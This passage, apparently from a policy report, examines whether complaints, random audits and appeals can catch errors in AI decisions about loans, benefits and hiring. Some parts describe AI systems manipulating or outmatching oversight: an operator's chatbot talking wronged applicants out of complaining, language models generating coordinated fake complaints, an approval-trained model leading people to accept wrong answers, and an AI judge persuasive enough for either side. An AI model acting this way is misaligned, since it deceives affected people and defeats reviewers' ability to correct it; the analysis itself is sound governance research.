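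People who use the Commission's form have to identify themselves. A separate channel, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the companies concerned, such as employees. A person rejected by a biased model therefore can't report it anonymously without such a connection.

Article 85 could supply the complaints for a statistical test, but it doesn't require authorities to count them by group, publish the totals or pool them across borders. If 156 complaints about one lender were spread evenly among 27 national authorities, each would receive about six, too few to reveal a pattern that would be clear from the combined file. A shared form recording the system, the decision and a few voluntary details about the person would solve much of this problem.

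### Errors that nobody reports

People rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. If an agency wrongly refuses 400 claims and wrongly pays another 400, nearly all the complaints will be about the refusals. If the agency then adjusts its system until complaints fall, it may end up paying more people who aren't entitled to the money.

People also can't report an error they don't know about. A rejected job applicant seldom learns who got the job or how well that person performed. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage may never get one, and so never have the chance to show they would have repaid it.

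Some people can't complain because they don't know they have been harmed. If a recruitment system shows an advertisement for a well-paid job mainly to men, a woman who never sees it won't know she missed it. A ride-hailing driver can't tell that the app offered a better trip to someone else unless drivers pool their records, as they do with FairFare.

The test takes longer when the system is more accurate. In the example with 100,000 decisions, if 4% were wrong and 2% of wronged people complained, there would be 80 complaints. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, there would be only four. Reaching 67 complaints would then take about 1.7 million decisions instead of about 84,000. In both cases, about 3,350 people would have been wronged by that point.

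This still assumes that only wronged people complain. If one in a thousand people with a correct decision also complains, the more accurate system will receive about 100 unfounded complaints alongside the four justified ones. Even if the system's error rate were twice as high for one group, that group's share of all complaints would barely change.

### Campaigns, fake complaints and persuasive chatbots

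The betting test assumes that complaints arrive independently, and a coordinated campaign breaks this assumption. In the worked example, if the first five complaints all come from the group, the gambler's money doubles five times to 32 and passes the threshold of 20. With 50 groups and a threshold of 1,000, ten complaints in a row from one group are enough to pass it. Such a run would almost never happen by chance, but one person with a language model could write ten different complaints in a few minutes.

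An operator could also use fake complaints to hide a problem. Each complaint from outside the group multiplies the money by 0.89, so about 26 of them would reduce 20 euros to 1 euro. Submitting them before the test raised an alarm could delay the alarm considerably.

Requiring a reference number for a real decision, and counting each decision once, would stop most invented complaints. It wouldn't stop a campaign among people with real decisions, and often it shouldn't, because when a charity tells claimants about a fault in the system, many may realise for the first time that they have grounds to complain. But their share of complaints will rise even if the system treats them no worse than anyone else. AI drafting tools, which are already adding to the number of complaints, can also raise a group's share if that group uses them more than others.

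A persuasive system could also talk people out of complaining. For example, an operator's chatbot might explain a wrong refusal so convincingly that the applicant gives up. If it dissuaded half of all wronged people, each group's share of complaints would stay the same, but the test would need twice as many decisions to raise an alarm. It could hide harm to one group completely if it dissuaded people in that group more than others. In the earlier example, cutting the group's complaint rate from 2% to 1% was enough to conceal an error rate twice as high as everyone else's.

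The experiments on AI persuasion make this a reasonable concern, but they didn't involve people deciding whether to complain. An operator could measure the effect by sending a randomly chosen tenth of refused applicants a plain letter instead of directing them to the chatbot. If those people complained much more often and their complaints succeeded at the same rate, the chatbot would be discouraging justified complaints. The operator could also let people register a complaint before they see the chatbot's explanation and withdraw it if they are satisfied.

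### What random audits add

In a random audit, investigators choose decisions at random and re-examine them whether or not anyone has complained, so they can find mistakes in people's favour and mistakes that the victims never noticed. A campaign of complaints can't affect which decisions they choose.

Investigators can also use audits to tell whether an alarm about a group reflects more errors or only more complaints. They estimate the error rate inside and outside the group, then divide the number of complaints by the estimated number of errors to find how readily each group complains. Dai and colleagues' first condition requires this figure.

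The disadvantage of an audit is the amount of work it takes. Even investigators who never make mistakes would need to examine about 550 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 8%. It makes sense to run a smaller audit all the time and use complaints to decide where to look more closely.

Less accurate investigators need far larger samples. If they are right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will label about 17.8% of decisions as wrong when 4% actually are, and about 20.6% when 8% are. They would need about 3,100 decisions from each group to detect that difference. If they share the system's blind spots, even a sample that large may not reveal the problem.

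Investigators can reduce this risk by contacting the people concerned. Rereading a file won't reveal that the man sending money is the claimant's brother, but a phone call might. A random sample would also include people who would never have complained, perhaps because they were too ill or didn't know they could.

Lenders can also test some refusals by approving the loans anyway and seeing whether they are repaid. A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment could approve 400 applicants chosen at random from those its model rates at 74%. If the model is right, about 296 of them will repay. If 340 repay, the bank has good evidence that it should be lending to people like them, and it can learn this without understanding the model. But the bank may have to wait years for the results, and if the model is right, about 104 of the loans will go unpaid.

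## The argument that appeal becomes symbolic, and the replies to it

An audit can show that a lender's model turns away reliable borrowers, but a customer who was refused still needs an appeal to get the decision changed. If no reviewer can tell whether the refusal was right, the appeal is only symbolic recourse, meaning that it exists in form but nobody can expect it to correct errors.

### Six steps to a symbolic appeal

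The argument that this will happen runs as follows:

1. Review reliably corrects errors only if the reviewer can recognise them.
2. As systems become more capable than their reviewers, reviewers lose that ability.
3. Operators and courts learn that most reversals are mistakes, so they make fewer of them.
4. The appeal survives anyway, because the law requires it and people want it.
5. People accept decisions more readily because they could have appealed.
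6. It is wrong to win people's acceptance with a safeguard that doesn't work.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition. Steps 2 to 5 are predictions, and evidence could show any of them to be wrong. Step 6 is a moral claim.

Step 2 is true only of some errors. A reviewer can spot another person's debt in an applicant's file however capable the lender's model is. A wrong inference from an accurate and complete file is much harder to spot, and the rest of the argument is about such errors.

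Step 3 is hard to reconcile with step 2. To learn that reversals are usually mistakes, someone has to find out which decisions were right, and step 2 assumes that reviewers can't tell. Lenders can find out by waiting to see whether applicants approved on appeal repay more often than the model predicted. A benefits agency usually has no such test, because later events don't show whether a claimant was too ill to work in a particular month.

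But courts may stop reversing decisions even if they have learned nothing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on *Chevron*, a US Supreme Court case that involved technical arguments about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A tribunal that can't follow an AI system's reasoning may also defer to it, whether or not the system deserves deference.

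The best evidence for step 5 comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments in which 7,651 people assessed decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. People tend to consider a machine's decisions less fair than a human judge's. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation closed this gap, even when the human barely scrutinised it, though only partly for some groups of participants. The human in these experiments reviewed a recommendation before the decision, not on appeal, and someone who has just lost her income may be harder to satisfy than a participant in a study. Still, an operator could apparently make its decisions seem much fairer by having a person look briefly at each file.

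*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites a related survey finding from China. The outward forms of law made policies seem more legitimate to respondents, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, and even for online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard and respected, had a larger effect. Green similarly warns that human oversight lets agencies adopt systems they couldn't otherwise defend.

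Step 6 relies on a distinction between two meanings of "legitimacy". Sociologists use the word for people's belief that someone exercises power rightfully, while philosophers usually mean that the power really is rightful. A symbolic appeal can strengthen the belief without making the power any more rightful.

Symbolic appeals harm the people whose claims the system wrongly refuses, even if, as a defender could argue, it is right 98% of the time and the appeals reassure everyone. A claimant who believes that a competent person has checked the refusal of her claim has less reason to go to a charity or a lawyer, so she may miss out on help that would have worked.

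### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The six steps depend on reviewers missing errors, but the legal philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making even if every decision is correct. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part. A legitimate procedure, he argues, must let people take part in public decisions and understand them, and growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

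Danaher adapts this from the political philosopher David Estlund, who worried about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If power is legitimate because it produces good results, and some people are better at producing them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund objects that a government owes the people it coerces reasons they can understand. Danaher thinks algorithms are even less likely than experts to provide such reasons.

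His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whichever shelf has space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know this is efficient, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route. A tribunal that needed an agency's software to find anything in a case file would be in the same position.

Danaher expects human review to fail as a remedy. Reviewers can't assess a system that nobody can interpret. If the law allowed only interpretable systems, most citizens and judges would still need experts to explain them, so power would pass to the experts.

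Personal AI assistants don't satisfy him either. Individuals lack the data that companies and governments hold, and someone else has to build the assistant. The people who do best with such tools may also be the ones who defer to them. He cites human-computer chess teams, in which a top-ranked player could be at a disadvantage for tending to second-guess the machine. A claimant with an AI advocate might therefore win her appeal without understanding her case any better.

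The threat is more serious the more understanding legitimacy requires. Danaher wants people to know more than a system's general purpose, but he doesn't demand very fine detail. A claimant who knows that income above a set limit means refusal, and who can check the figure, probably understands enough, but one who learns only that the system identifies people likely to be overpaid does not.

Many existing institutions also fall short of this standard. Danaher accepts that people already rely on experts, but he regards this as a compromise that society should improve on if it can. He also doesn't want to dismantle every useful system, since algorithms may catch more tax evasion or avoid some human prejudices. A later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, argues that algorithmic government can free people as well as enslave them.

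### Letting the better decision-maker decide

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He sees no general right to have a human do a task if machines make fewer mistakes at it. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which found that relying on machine predictions could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20% to 10%.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. In a short essay for Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he would leave enforcement to mandatory audits or an ombudsman, arguing that individual appeals can add errors and tend to favour people with money and know-how.

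His example is the computer-estimated exam grades of 2020. Suppose a grading system wrongly marks down 500 students at rich schools and 500 at poor ones. If 40% of the first group appeal but only 10% of the second, and reviewers correct 85% of the appealed grades, 170 students at rich schools and about 43 at poor schools get the right grade. Fewer students have wrong grades, but the poor schools' share of the remaining errors rises from 50% to 58%. If universities have a fixed number of places, some students at poor schools are worse off than if nobody had appealed.

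This is a good reason to audit the whole system and correct all similar cases at once. It is a weaker reason to do without individual appeals, and another of Huq's examples supports keeping them. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those flags were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of the flags were false, which Huq considers not much better than flipping a coin. But if the lower rate had applied to every flagged claim, Michigan would have made about 16,500 fewer false accusations.

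A right to a well-calibrated system also does nothing for a person whose case a good system decides wrongly. If the system is right 98% of the time and meets every standard, a claimant among the other 2% has received all she was entitled to. Auditors have to recognise errors too, so a large capability gap makes auditing harder for the same reason it makes appeals harder, except where later events show whether a decision was correct.

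Huq limits his claim to predictions that a system can learn from past data. In 2020 he thought machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical element and would remain so for the foreseeable future. Solove and Matsumi (2024) likewise argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms can't yet handle. They add that humans often review algorithmic output badly. If both claims are right, humans need to make such decisions themselves, because having them review an algorithm's decision is a poor substitute.

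Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would let AI decide legal questions as well, if it became good enough. He would evaluate an AI judge by its opinions, regardless of how it produced them. In his test, a program and, say, ten average human judges perform the same tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. For questions of law, the criterion is persuasion, because a panel persuaded by the program's argument for a result has concluded that the result is correct.

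In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country where people write the laws and a program called Judge.AI applies them. The program can also advise people before they act, which might prevent some disputes.

Volokh's test works only if the panel can tell a sound opinion from a merely convincing one. Otherwise, a program that could write a winning opinion for either side would pass whichever side it chose. A large capability gap makes it doubtful that the panel could tell the difference. People accepted more wrong answers from the model that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval, and participants in Carro and colleagues' study were right only 58% of the time after reading a debate.

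Volokh's partial answer is that, on an open legal question, there may be no right answer beyond what competent lawyers find convincing after hearing both sides. But many appeals about loans and benefits concern facts, such as whether a claimant lived alone in June, which don't depend on who argues better. Volokh proposes a separate test for those appeals.

### Being heard

A hearing may be worth having even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research into procedural justice, or how people judge the way an authority treats them. People are more willing to accept decisions, even those that go against them, when they have had a say and the authority seems neutral, treats them with respect and explains itself.

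These benefits may not require a human. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested public attitudes to AI judges in two experiments. People generally thought human judges were fairer, but in some circumstances a robot court seemed no less fair than a human one.

Huq doubts that a human hearing is always more respectful than an automated one. A powerful stranger may examine a person's failings, rank them in a few minutes and perhaps come to dislike the person. Some people would rather deal with a machine that doesn't judge them. He adds that a criminal court may be as baffling as an algorithm to a defendant without legal training. But he admits that he may not have a complete answer to the view that the law earns people's allegiance by treating them as equal citizens who take part in its decisions.

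Whether a hearing that can't change the result is still respectful depends largely on honesty about its purpose. A surgeon who meets a family to explain why an operation is impossible, and listens to them, treats them with respect even though they can't change the answer. The same meeting would be an insult if the surgeon had invited them to argue for the operation. An agency can likewise show respect by asking a claimant how a refusal has affected her life. But if it calls this an appeal, it misleads her, and she may lose a day's pay to attend.

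A reviewer who can't assess a decision may still be able to soften it, for example by continuing a benefit for two months or spreading a debt over three years. Huq objects that mercy can't be the basis of a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. But lawmakers can give reviewers power over the timing and consequences of a decision, and give everyone the right to ask for its use. What the claimant says can then change the outcome, and the reviewer has to understand her circumstances, which is much easier than understanding the system's reasoning.

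### Whether people would still want a human

Some people may still want human reviewers after seeing evidence that AI systems catch more errors. If so, accuracy is probably not their only reason. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city went back to human decisions under community pressure, although these had a far lower success rate. He doesn't say how much residents knew about the difference. People also tend to forgive a human's mistake more readily than a machine's, so accuracy figures alone may not persuade them.

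The public's preference for human decisions may change as people get used to AI. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that this preference may eventually give way to calls for decisions by AI. Huq thinks that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation.

Such preferences also call for caution because people who have already lost have an incentive to want an inaccurate reviewer. Suppose 2% of appealed refusals are wrong, and an appellant does not know whether hers is one of them. She has about a 16% chance of winning before a reviewer who is right 85% of the time, but about a 3% chance before one who is right 99% of the time. An appellant who knows that her refusal is wrong, however, should want the more accurate reviewer.

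Researchers would do better to ask which reviewer people would choose before they know whether they will ever need one. Respondents should also know how often each reviewer is wrong, and that they will share the cost of wrongful awards as taxpayers or customers.

### Restraining the operator

Appeals also put pressure on the operator. While MiDAS was making false accusations of fraud, penalties raised the Michigan agency's revenue from $3 million to $69 million. An operator that profits from its errors needs someone to oppose it, and a reviewer can demand the file, the reasons and the name of a responsible official without understanding the model. Huq accepts that legal rights can slow a government down. If an agency must put effort into defending every decision, it may make fewer doubtful ones.

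Losing appeals often costs an insurer too little to matter, because it can pay the few people who appeal and still gain from refusing everyone else. Fines for wrongful refusals could change this, but a tribunal has to know which refusals were wrong before it can impose them.

Huq doubts that scattered individuals can restrain a powerful institution. He argues that half a century of procedural rights in American criminal justice shows how easily the state finds other ways to get what it wants.

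A further weakness of private appeal bodies is that they depend on the company they review. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* gives the example of the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook. Such bodies have improved transparency, but relying on the company can limit their independence, their access to data and what happens after they rule.

Appeals therefore restrain an operator best when an outsider can act on the records they produce, as the Amsterdam court did when Uber couldn't show that its team in Krakow had spoken to drivers.

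### Contesting the rule

People who can't contest how a system applied a rule may still be able to contest the rule. A bank might reject a borrower because its model puts her chance of repaying at 74%, below the bank's threshold of 80%. She may have no idea whether the estimate is right, but she can argue that the threshold is too high. If the bank's lending committee considers a threshold of 75%, it might learn that it would make 300 more loans and that about 69 of them would go unpaid. The committee depends on the model for this forecast, but it can decide for itself whether 231 good loans are worth 69 bad ones.

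*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes that institutions people already recognise, such as legislatures and regulators, should adopt the rules for AI systems with serious effects. These institutions would publish their reasons for the trade-offs and revise the rules on a schedule. People could petition for a change, and the institution would have to respond. Caputo would also require a new legal process whenever an agency's update to a system effectively changes the rule the system applies.

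Changing a rule can take years, which may be too late for the borrower who asked. Some systems also have no rule in any useful sense. If thousands of small weights determine who counts as "unreliable", people can petition against little except the use of the system itself. Even a public consultation may be one-sided if the operator's AI can argue better than anyone else, as models argued better than champion debaters on British policy.

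### Making institutions easier to examine

Caputo thinks AI could make government easier to examine. Agencies need experts to deal with complicated matters, but expertise makes them hard to oversee, a problem he calls the "capability-accountability trap". American law has responded by requiring records, reasons and disclosure, but these requirements have accumulated until few people can follow them. In one recent case, an agency took three years to change a single number in an air pollution standard, because it had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

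AI could help courts and the public by translating technical material, identifying the assumptions behind a conclusion and searching huge records cheaply. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. He is less sure that better methods of interpreting and supervising AI will one day let courts verify the substance of decisions.

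If the operator has kept the version of the AI system that decided a claim, an investigator can rerun the claim 1,000 times, changing one fact each time. Human officials can't be tested this way, which gives software a large advantage. The tests show how the system behaves, but they can't establish whether its conclusion about a particular claimant was correct.

Judges who use AI to examine AI may end up trusting a second system that they can't check, which is close to what Danaher fears from personal assistants. Deference to audited systems could also make individual appeals more symbolic. If an audit finds that a system is right 98% of the time, a court that defers to the system will turn away wrongly refused claimants along with those rightly refused. To prevent this, courts would have to limit their deference to questions about the system as a whole and still hear evidence about the individual.

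### What makes a second look real

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that appeals can become symbolic, because organisations can win deference by displaying procedures that change little. To prevent this, an appeal system must stop the operator from choosing which cases the reviewer hears or withholding the record. Deadlines should be short and published, and an operator's silence should not count as a refusal. Reviewers should have to respond to substantial points, and a public register should list appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed.

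These conditions help more when the operator is unwilling than when the reviewer is outmatched. Full access to the record does little for a reviewer who can't follow it, and such a reviewer can respond to every point in an appeal by repeating the system's reasons.

Another question in the paper is whether people can "challenge decisions and sometimes win". Winning sometimes isn't enough, because a reviewer who reverses decisions at random will produce some winners. People with justified appeals also have to win much more often than other people who appeal.

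Operators can also avoid promising more than their review delivers. In a refusal letter, they could explain that a person will check the applicant's income, the documents and the rule the system applied, but won't recalculate the system's estimate. They could also state how often such estimates have turned out to be wrong. Fewer people might accept the refusal after reading this, but those who did would know that no one had checked the estimate.
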